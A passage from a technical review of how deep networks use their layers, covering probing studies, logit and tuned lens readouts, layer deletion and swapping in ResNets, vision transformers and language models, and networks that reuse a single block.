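| Distance: average error in metres (lower is better) | 1.127 | 1.076 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.992 |

Average precision is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random one. Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5 and distance at layer 8. Sanghavi concludes from this that the network represents local structure before the layout of the whole scene. The gap between the peaks is weak evidence for this, because the distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the precision given. Probes with an extra hidden layer did best at layer 6 for distance and at layers 6 and 7 for boundaries, so they showed no such delay. The speed of the improvement is better evidence, because by layer 3 the linear probes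 had made 96% of their total improvement on boundaries but only 20% on distance.

Both properties are harder to read at layer 12. Boundaries there are barely easier to read than in an untrained copy of the network, where average precision is about 0.6 from layer 3 onwards. This fits the idea that a classifier can discard information it doesn't need to name the image.

Sanghavi also tested how the network encodes distance by removing one direction from its activations. A linear probe estimates distance as w · h + b, where h is the activation vector of a patch, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant. Subtracting the component of h along w increased the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. At layer 8, the error rose from 0.875 to 1.601 metres. Removing a random direction increased the error by 9% at layer 0 and by less than 2% at the other layers Sanghavi reports.

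This result is less informative than it looks. Removing the component along w makes w · h zero, so the probe predicts b for every patch and its error is almost bound to rise. A random direction in 768 dimensions will barely overlap with w, so removing it hardly changes the prediction. As Sanghavi acknowledges, the experiment shows that the probe depends on the direction w, but not that the network uses distance to classify images.

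In another experiment, Sanghavi took the component along w from one image and inserted it into another with very different distances. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the predicted distance remained one layer later and 18% remained at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi infers that each layer partly recomputes distance. However, each layer's probe reads its own direction, so the effect would also shrink if the direction that encodes distance changed gradually from layer to layer, as the directions of many features do in language models.

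### The order of grammar and meaning in BERT

Traditional software for analysing language first labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, and then identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and every position can draw on the whole sentence, including later words.

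For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ

Here sₗ is the weight on layer l, and the weights sum to one. If a probe puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 4, 6 and 10, the centre of gravity is 6.8. The other measure, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes that can use only the layers up to l. It weights each layer number by Δₗ, the improvement in the probe's score when layer l becomes available:

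expected layer = Σₗ l · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

Tenney and colleagues report the same general order by both measures. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, and each task relied on layers at about the same relative depth in both. This supports the assumption, at least for these two models, that a deeper network spreads the same steps over more layers.

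The order holds only on average. Tenney and colleagues found that in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 they labelled it as the thing being "smoked", and between layers 3 and 7 they changed the label from a place to an organisation, meaning the sports team. The word's role in the sentence apparently helped determine what kind of name it was.

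#### Challenges to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that the expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the traditional order, but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. They also object that the most semantic tasks draw on nearly all the layers, so an average layer number does not show where those tasks are located. In a 24-layer model, a probe that relied equally on all the layers would have the same average, 12.5, as one that relied equally on layers 12 and 13 alone.

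For every task, the largest single improvement came within the first four layers. Niu and colleagues argue that another interpretation fits the results equally well, in which simple, grammatical and semantic information are all present throughout BERT and semantic information is the most evenly spread.

They then built a probe that selects both tokens and layers, and applied it to ten other tasks. Simple properties such as sentence length depended on lower layers, but the grammatical and semantic tasks could not be told apart by layer. The layers that the probe relied on varied between sentences and between training runs, while its choice of tokens varied less. For example, it relied on the verb at almost every layer to identify the tense of a sentence.

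A task's expected layer also depends on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that several tasks have a higher expected layer when the relevant words are further apart. Among examples of similar length, grammatical relations always had a lower expected layer than the names of people, places and organisations. But the order reversed when the relations in the test set spanned nine or more tokens and the names only three to five.

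Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different orderings of seven tasks by varying these lengths. The data still rule out most of the 5,040 possible orderings, but part of what looks like a sequence from grammar to meaning may be a sequence from short connections to long ones.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses one kind of probe to recover all the grammatical links in simple sentences, which avoids comparing unrelated tasks. In BERT, the links inside phrases such as "a major stir" became readable in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its subject or object. This is good evidence that small structures become readable before large ones. But links to the main verb usually span more words, so the order could reflect distance within the sentence rather than grammatical structure.

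### Word identity and inflection in newer models

BERT is small and old by current standards. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters in six languages. They tested for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural, rather than repeating the earlier tasks. In English, linear probes identified the inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at all depths. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 80% to 100% and fell in later layers. The largest drop was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

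A word's dictionary form and its inflection can both be read out from the start, but the dictionary form becomes harder to read out with depth. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflection because it constrains which words can follow, and move away from the identity of the current word as they take in more context. This fits the experiments on split words, in which the word just read was easiest to recover in early layers. However, there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, so some of the difference may arise because dictionary forms are harder to identify.

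To test whether the probes had only memorised words, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the dictionary form at every depth. A vector that identifies "walked" lets a probe memorise that the dictionary form is "walk", just as it would a random label. Early layers therefore clearly distinguish individual word forms, but the experiment doesn't show that they group "walk" and "walked" together.

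### What a successful probe does not show

A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. An image classifier might represent distance because distance helps it recognise objects, or only because distance correlates with textures it uses for something else. To find out which, researchers have to intervene and check whether the network's own output changes, as in the swap of Texas for California. Li and Subramani shifted activations from one inflection to another but judged the result with their probes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models would have written different words.

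A probe can succeed at a layer that did not compute the property, because the residual stream may have carried it there from an earlier layer. Even when accuracy rises sharply, the layer may have only converted existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. When accuracy falls, later layers may have lost the information or kept it in a form that the probe cannot read.

Correlated properties also make probe results harder to interpret. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe can predict the category from the word's identity alone. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much of a layer's activity a property accounts for. In a speech model, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%, but the two figures are not on a common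 scale, so they don't show which property accounts for more of the activity.

Shen and colleagues predicted a layer's activations from a list of known properties, rather than the properties from the activations. They then left out one property and measured how much worse the prediction became. Grammatical and lexical properties each improved the prediction even when the other was already included. This method is a better test of what a layer represents, but it still cannot show which of those properties the network uses.

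### Reading predictions before the last layer

Another way to read a layer is to see what the model would predict from it. The logit lens does this, but it is unreliable in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token itself.

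Skipping the remaining layers amounts to assuming that they add nothing. In fact they may add a similar vector every time, and the output step may depend on it. Features can also change direction between layers. The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix Aₗ and a learned vector bₗ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = output step(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The model stays fixed, and training adjusts only A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The lens's predictions were much more accurate than those of the logit lens and tended to approach the final prediction smoothly, layer by layer. A lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to have an unusually large effect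 on the model's output, so the lens seems to use some of the same information as the model.

This convergence is some of the best evidence that language models refine their predictions gradually. But the smooth curves are averages over millions of tokens, and they could look just as smooth if each token's prediction changed abruptly, at a layer that varied from token to token.

#### From common tokens to specific ones

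In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow the top prediction through the layers of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Almost 80% of these first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. First-layer predictions outside the thousand most common tokens nearly always changed. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that a model starts with common tokens when it has little information about the context, then replaces them with ones that fit.

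The early guesses of common tokens may come from the tuned lens rather than from the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as it can, so even if an early layer contained no useful information, the lens would still learn to output the average distribution of next tokens, in which common tokens rank highest. The logit lens mostly gives rarer tokens in early layers, although Gupta and colleagues have good reason to distrust it there.

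The researchers trained another lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, and "the" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training bias a less likely explanation. Still, the first-layer guesses may mainly show that early layers contain little information about the next token.

Function words become the top prediction in early layers. When a model's final prediction was a determiner, such as "the" or "a", that word first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Word frequency explains at least part of this difference, because a lens that always output "the" would be right from the first layer whenever the final prediction was "the".

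The results for facts are harder to explain by frequency. When Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, correctly gave a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20, and the third, which is easy to predict after "New York", at around layer 12.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use fewer layers for easier predictions, while Csordás and colleagues saw no deeper computation for harder questions. These findings may be compatible despite their apparent conflict, because the lens shows only when an answer becomes readable, and later layers may do just as much computation afterwards.

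#### Collecting the options and choosing one

When the models answered questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as the letters A to D, the valid options usually rose to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the network. The later layers then determined which one became the answer.

Gupta and colleagues tested this account with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They had Pythia-6.9B label a review as "positive" or "negative" and took the vector from the position where the answer would appear. They then inserted this vector at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did it after the middle layers, it answered "positive" or "negative".

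Patching does not depend on the lens, so it independently confirms that the model settles on a set of options before the later layers. It is less informative about when the model chooses one of them. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in only three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B it placed the change too late, partly because the invalid option "neutral" ranked among the top predictions.

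### Reading class labels inside vision transformers

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the equivalent of the logit lens to seven vision transformers. They took the vectors after each block and multiplied them by the matrix that the network normally uses to score the classes at the end. They then measured how highly the correct class ranked:

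r = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (total number of classes)

With 1,000 classes, r is 1 if the correct class ranks first and still 0.9 if a hundred others rank above it. An early block can therefore have a high average r while ranking many classes above the correct one.

The average score rose over the blocks in all seven models, for both the class token and the image patches. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for between 52% and 90% of patches, and the highest figure came from a model with only 100 classes. Most of the models had not used the patches' vectors to score classes during training, so this readout might not have worked on them.

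Image patches depend on one another to identify the correct class. In one model, blocking attention between patches reduced the share that identified it from 60.73% to 0.12%, while blocking their attention to the class token made no difference. Patches showing the labelled object identified the class earlier than background patches did, but in deeper blocks both had high scores. Removing the background from the input reduced the share of object patches that identified the class from 72% to 45%.

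In both vision transformers and language models, the eventual answer becomes easier to read as depth increases, but the two readouts can detect different things. A language model's input and output use the same vocabulary, so the logit lens can show the token just read as well as the next one. A vision transformer takes in patches and produces class scores, so its class readout can't show an edge, a texture or a distance, and an early layer that represents all of these well can still score poorly. The targets also differ. All the patches of a zebra photograph, including those that show only grass, can come to indicate "zebra", whereas each position in a text has its own next token.

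## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated

A readout shows at which layer an answer becomes readable, but not which layers the network needed to reach it. Removing a layer tests this more directly. If every layer builds on the one before, removing any of them should ruin the output.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested how removing a single layer or block affects a trained image network. They first trained a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain convolutional network, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any one and connect its neighbours directly. Accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they removed. They then removed single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet made of 54 residual blocks. This made no noticeable difference for most blocks,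 and the error rose modestly when they removed one of the few that shrink the feature maps. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

### Counting paths

A residual block adds its output to its input, so three blocks compute:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

In a residual network with three blocks, the signal can go through each block's function f or bypass it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path bypasses all three blocks, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Deleting f₂ removes every path that uses it and leaves four: the one that bypasses everything, the one through f₁, the one through f₃, and the one through f₁ and then f₃. A plain three-layer network has only one path, f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), and deleting any layer breaks it.

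A ResNet with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block halves the number. Most paths are much shorter than the network. With 54 blocks, more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks. Veit and colleagues therefore compared a ResNet to an ensemble of shallower networks, which should get worse gradually as it loses members. The error did rise gradually as they removed more blocks. With ten blocks gone, it was still only about 20%, although a thousandth of the paths remained. (The paper gives a millionth, but 2⁴⁴/2⁵⁴ is about a thousandth.) Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually.

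This robustness depends on how much each block adds to its input, which the number of paths doesn't measure. Suppose that each of three blocks multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to that input. The network turns an input of 1 into 1.1³, or 1.331. Removing one block halves the number of paths but lowers the output by only 9%, to 1.21. If each block instead added a full copy of its input, removing one would halve the output from 8 to 4.

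In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), one reviewer gave a simpler reason why removing a block from a deep residual network does little harm. The reviewer had measured the outputs of individual blocks and found them small compared with their sum. Another reviewer pointed out that the expansion into 2ⁿ separate paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. For a nonlinear block, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) is not the sum of f₂(y₀) and f₂(f₁(y₀)), so the paths through f₂ are not separate terms that can be added or removed.

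The experiments are still strong evidence against strict composition in ResNets, but they fit smooth refinement as well as ensemble averaging.

### Deletions and swaps in language models

Transformer layers also add their outputs to a running sum, so language models might tolerate deletion too. Lad and colleagues removed single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original models' top predictions.

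The first layer was an exception in every model. Removing it or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. This fits Lad and colleagues' description of the layer as an extension of the token lookup. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but most of the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed the same.

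In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Let A and B be the functions that two neighbouring layers apply to the residual stream h:

usual order: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

B removed: h + A(h)

If A(h) is small compared with h, B gives nearly the same output whether or not A runs first, and both orders produce about h + A(h) + B(h). Removing B drops the B(h) term. The result suggests that a middle layer contributes something useful, but that most of that contribution doesn't depend on what the adjacent layer added.

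Swapping neighbouring layers can't show whether order matters over longer distances. In the Dallas example, the model has to find Texas before it can use Texas to find Austin. If those two steps are ten layers apart, swapping any two neighbouring layers between them leaves the steps in the right order.

### The second half of a language model

Csordás and colleagues looked at which layers depend on which, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model school mathematics problems, skipped one layer and measured how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

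change = ‖(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (h̄_{l+1} − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖

Here h is the residual stream in the normal run and h̄ is the stream in the run with the skipped layer. The change is 0 if layer l adds the same vector in both runs, and 1 if the difference between the two vectors is as long as the vector from the normal run. The reported value is the maximum over positions and prompts, so a dependence that mattered for only a few tokens would still count.

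Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed the later layers much less, but affected the prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

In another version of the test, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a later position can use a layer's output only through attention in the layers above it. But that decline would be gradual, and the measured effect dropped sharply around the middle. The first half seems to build information that later tokens use, while the second half seems to work mostly on predicting the next token.

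Other measurements change at about the same depth. From the middle onwards, the vector each layer adds is much shorter relative to the stream, until it grows again in the last few layers. Its direction changes too. An addition at right angles to the stream suggests a new feature, one that points against the stream suggests erasure, and one that points along it strengthens what is already there. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half tend to erase features, while those in the second half tend to strengthen them. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the final prediction around the middle.

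#### Harder questions and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in steps, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems of different difficulty and with questions that require different numbers of facts. They summarised where the computation happens with a depth score:

d = Σₗ l · eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. The score rises if later layers matter more. The score stayed flat as problems became harder and as the number of facts increased. In individual arithmetic problems, the model also stopped using the numbers in the question at about the same depth, whether they belonged to an early or late step of the calculation.

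The score measures only effects on later positions, so it could miss extra layers that help only with the next token. It also comes from 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The score is good evidence that harder questions don't shift the whole computation deeper, but not that every token is processed the same way.

The researchers also asked what a deeper model does with its additional layers. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This is consistent with the larger model doing the same computation in smaller steps. But the maps left some of the larger model's activations unexplained, so it may also do new computation.

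Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones still generally performed better, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other aspects of size. Small models that the team trained from scratch on mathematics also used more layers for later steps of a calculation, particularly when they weren't trained to predict the text of the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce this pattern. A transformer can therefore learn to use more depth for longer calculations, and general training on text may partly explain why large models don't.

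#### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and measured it in three ways. The first is the layer where additions to the residual stream change from erasing its contents to strengthening them. The second is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives these depths for school mathematics problems, as fractions of the network's total depth.

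| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Divergence halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of 32B | 64 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

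By the first measure, the switch comes at nearly the same fraction of the layers in small and large models, so larger models have more layers both before and after it. The DeepSeek-R1 versions, which learned to write out long chains of reasoning, did not switch later than the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models reason better because they write more steps, not because they compute more per token. They also found similar fractions for everyday language questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics.

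But the three measures give different depths for the switch. In the 32B model, it comes at 73% of depth by the first measure and above 90% by the other two. The latter would leave less than a tenth of the network for refinement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole second half only refines. The value of 0.07 for one model is almost certainly a failure of the measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

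### Easy and hard predictions

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that easier tokens become readable in earlier layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) also found that many predictions change late. It measured the depth at which the lens settles on the token the model will produce. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. Across all six, the share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

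A language model's top prediction can settle late even if the late layers make only small changes to the residual stream. If the two leading tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.9, adding 0.2 to the second makes it the top prediction.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, which found some evidence that models adjust how much of their depth they use. The researchers gave models short stories about family relations. In an easy story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to supply the word "daughter" to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Harder stories chain up to ten relations. Every answer is a single token, so the researchers could follow one computation through the layers without averaging over a long answer.

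In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens first showed correct answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference, perhaps because they performed poorly on all the stories. In nearly all the models, the probability of family words fell again in the final layers, which fits the idea that these layers adjust confidence.

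Curth and colleagues also tracked how information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at a single layer and position. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, the information has not yet moved to other positions. In longer stories it generally moved at an earlier layer, so the model spent more layers combining the relations. This adjustment to story length was clearer in models fine-tuned on the stories, especially when the researchers did not try to preserve the models' general language ability.

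*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a method for choosing which layers of a trained model to skip or repeat for each input. On harder tasks, the method used the layers more evenly, particularly in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Pretrained models therefore adapt their depth modestly, and the effect is easiest to see when the answer is a single token. The experiments by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues combined many tokens or measured overall changes in the residual stream, either of which could hide the effect.

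### Why a removable layer may not be idle

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) lists nine studies concluding that language models use their depth inefficiently, because many layers are redundant or make only small changes. Much of this evidence comes from removing or comparing layers, and neither method can show that a layer does nothing.

If two layers each supply enough information for the right answer, removing one has no effect, but removing both makes the network fail. Testing each layer separately would then make both look unimportant. Later layers can also correct errors introduced by earlier ones, which Lad and colleagues call self-repair. After a deletion, a later layer may do work that it doesn't do in the intact model, so the test can underestimate what the missing layer normally contributes.

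The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite experiments in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, with little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics. Other studies also found the largest losses in mathematics. A layer that seems redundant on ordinary text may be essential for calculations, which are rare in such text.

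Small changes also add up when a model writes more than one word. Suppose removing a layer leaves 95% of the top predictions unchanged, and each change is independent of the others. The chance that 20 predictions all stay the same is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Many of the changed predictions could be equally good, but one wrong digit in a calculation is enough to make the answer wrong.

#### Similar layers can still add new information

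Researchers also identify redundant layers by how little the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show why this is misleading. They use a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. From it they calculate a different kind of effective depth:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) · ρₖ)

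Here L is the number of layers and ρₖ is the average similarity of layers that are k apart. D equals L if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical.

Now suppose every layer adds something equally large and unrelated to what the others add. The stream after layer l then has a similarity of l/m to the stream after a later layer m. With three layers, the first and second have a similarity of 1/2, the second and third 2/3, and the first and third 1/3. The average for neighbours is 7/12, so D = 3/(1 + 2 · (2/3 · 7/12 + 1/3 · 1/3)) = 1.5. In general D = 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. In a 32-layer model of this kind, the last two layers would have a similarity of 31/32, or 97%, even though the last layer's contribution is new.

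Gahtan and colleagues measured D in 16 language models. Those with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers. The scores are low mostly because the models add everything to one stream. However, 15 of the 16 models scored 20–44% below 2L/(L + 1), largely because the additions made by different layers are correlated. Layers that repeat or reinforce one another would produce such correlations, so this is some evidence for refinement or averaging, but it doesn't show that any layers are unused.

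### Removing blocks from vision transformers

Vision transformers have the same residual structure as language models, so they might respond to deletion in the same way. Viespoli and Nanni (2026) tested this in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* by removing the blocks whose outputs were most similar to their inputs. The largest DINOv2 model lost less than 1% of its original accuracy when they removed 8 of its 40 blocks, and 1.6% when they removed 10.

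ViT-Base, a 12-block classifier, was far more fragile. Its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points when one block was removed, and from 80.3% to 3.3% when four were. DeiT-Base has the same architecture but was trained with less data and more augmentation (random changes to the training images), and it tolerated about twice as many removals. The number of removable layers therefore depends partly on training. The comparison with DINOv2 is less clear, because that model differs in depth, width and training.

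The details also differ from earlier findings in language models, where attention parts are consistently the easiest to remove, removing MLPs is very harmful, and removing whole blocks is among the worst options. In the vision transformers, the attention parts seemed the most redundant in DINOv2, while the MLPs seemed the most redundant in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. Removing ten whole blocks from DINOv2 also did less damage than removing only the attention parts of ten blocks, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or only the MLPs, which left 89.5%. This may be because an MLP without its attention part receives inputs unlike those it learned to process, and removing both avoids this mismatch.

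Ma, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *Short-LVLM*, removed the same randomly chosen layers from Qwen, a language model, and from Qwen-VL-Chat, a version that also accepts images. With 20% of the layers removed, Qwen kept 85.1% of its performance and Qwen-VL-Chat only 65.8%. Successive layers were also less similar to one another in a second model that accepts images and text than in its language-only counterpart. These results suggest that processing images and text together leaves fewer layers that can be removed without much loss, but the researchers used different tests for the two kinds of model, which may account for part of the performance gap.

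### Repeating blocks

If neighbouring layers do similar things, one layer applied several times might replace them. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tried this with the 12-layer version of DINOv2. They divided the network into two, three or four phases, each a run of consecutive layers with similar activations. For each phase they trained one new layer, which they applied as many times as the phase had layers. The new layers had to reproduce the activations of every original layer, not just the final output.

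The table compares the results with those of two original DINOv2 models. For each task, the researchers trained a linear readout on top of each network. Segmentation means labelling every pixel with the kind of thing it shows, and the distance task is to estimate how far each surface is from the camera.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Distance error in metres (lower is better) |
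|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reused blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| 3 reused blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| 4 reused blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 Base (12 blocks) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 Small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Two reused blocks recovered 96% of the original accuracy in naming objects, and three recovered 98%. Results were weaker on the other tasks. Two blocks recovered only 83% of the segmentation score, and even four did worse than the small DINOv2 model. Reused blocks seem better at capturing what an image shows than where things are in it.

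Jacobs and colleagues also replaced individual layers of DINOv2 with others. The network worked adequately when the replacement came from the same phase, but collapsed when it came from a different phase. The order of layers therefore matters across phases, even if it matters little between neighbours. This qualifies the results of swapping neighbouring layers in language models, since most of those swaps would have been within a single phase.

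The reused blocks do not prove that the original layers within a phase are copies of each other. Each block was trained specifically to imitate several layers, with a learned signal for which layer to imitate next. An untrained vision transformer was also easier to imitate than a trained one, so some of the similarity between layers comes from the architecture rather than from training.

Training can also make layers more similar. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training. When Jacobs and colleagues used more of it to train small vision transformers, the layers became more alike and reused blocks approximated them more accurately. A network trained this way has already had to work with missing layers, so its tolerance of deletion is weak evidence of how other networks use their depth.

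### One block at every depth

A stronger test is to train a network whose middle layers all share one set of weights. The network is still deep, but each of these layers applies the same operation. If the progression from edges to objects requires specialised layers, it should disappear in this network.

In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared convolutional networks that repeat one module with ordinary networks of the same depth. The two kinds reached similar accuracy at each depth, and their features became useful for classification at almost the same rate through the layers. In a network with four different residual blocks, linear probes classified 81.6% of test images correctly after the first block and 90.6% after the fourth. In a network that applied one block four times, the figures were 82.3% and 90.3%.

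The researchers then generated images that strongly activated individual filters in each pass. The same filters responded to edges and textures in early passes and to more abstract patterns in later ones. A filter can change what it detects because its input changes from simple local measurements in the first pass to the results of earlier passes, which already cover a larger part of the image. Generated images are imperfect evidence, as in other networks, but the probes show the same gradual progress without them.

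Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the growing receptive field could explain this, using networks that find the path through a maze. In small mazes, eight layers are enough for a unit to depend on the whole maze, but accuracy kept improving beyond a depth of 20. They also tried filters with gaps between the weights, which cover a larger area without extra layers. With these, the repeated networks solved 75.1% of small mazes at a depth of 8 and 95.2% at a depth of 20. Additional passes therefore help even when each unit already depends on the whole maze, presumably because the network needs several steps to work out the path.

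#### Vision transformers with a single block

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, repeated the experiment with vision transformers, whose first layer already has access to the whole image. They compared a model that applies one block 12 times with an ordinary 12-block model trained in the same way. The single-block model had a tenth of the parameters and classified 77.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary model.

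The same neurons again responded to simple textures in early passes and to more structured patterns in later ones. Accuracy stayed low for about the first six passes and then rose sharply. The attention head that was best at finding the labelled object was most reliable around the middle passes, then became less reliable while accuracy kept improving. The network therefore went through distinct stages even though every pass used the same weights. Some parts of the weights mattered more in certain passes, so a single block may contain several functions and use them at different times.

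Replacing 12 separate blocks with one repeated block seems to require a wide block. In a narrower model, with 384 numbers per token instead of 768, the single block reached only 68.1%, compared with 78.2% for 12 separate blocks. More passes during training did not close the gap, but widening the block helped substantially.

Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, found a similar gap and reduced it by letting part of the block change with depth. Their model stores four versions of the MLP and mixes their weights in different proportions at each pass, while the attention weights stay the same. In a small vision transformer, this raised accuracy from 70.6% with a single fixed block to 78.2%, close to the 79.9% of a network with 12 separate blocks. In a model twice as wide, it reached 83.0%, about the same as the 82.8% with separate blocks. A narrow network evidently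 benefits from different weights at different depths, though a wide one can do nearly as well by reusing the same weights.

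## How whole representations change with architecture and training objective

Most comparisons between image and language networks change the data, the architecture and the training objective at once. A few studies come closer to changing one factor at a time. Unit 40 in a ResNet layer has no counterpart in a vision transformer, so most of these studies compare which photographs or sentences receive similar vectors in each layer, rather than single units.

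### Measuring how alike two layers are

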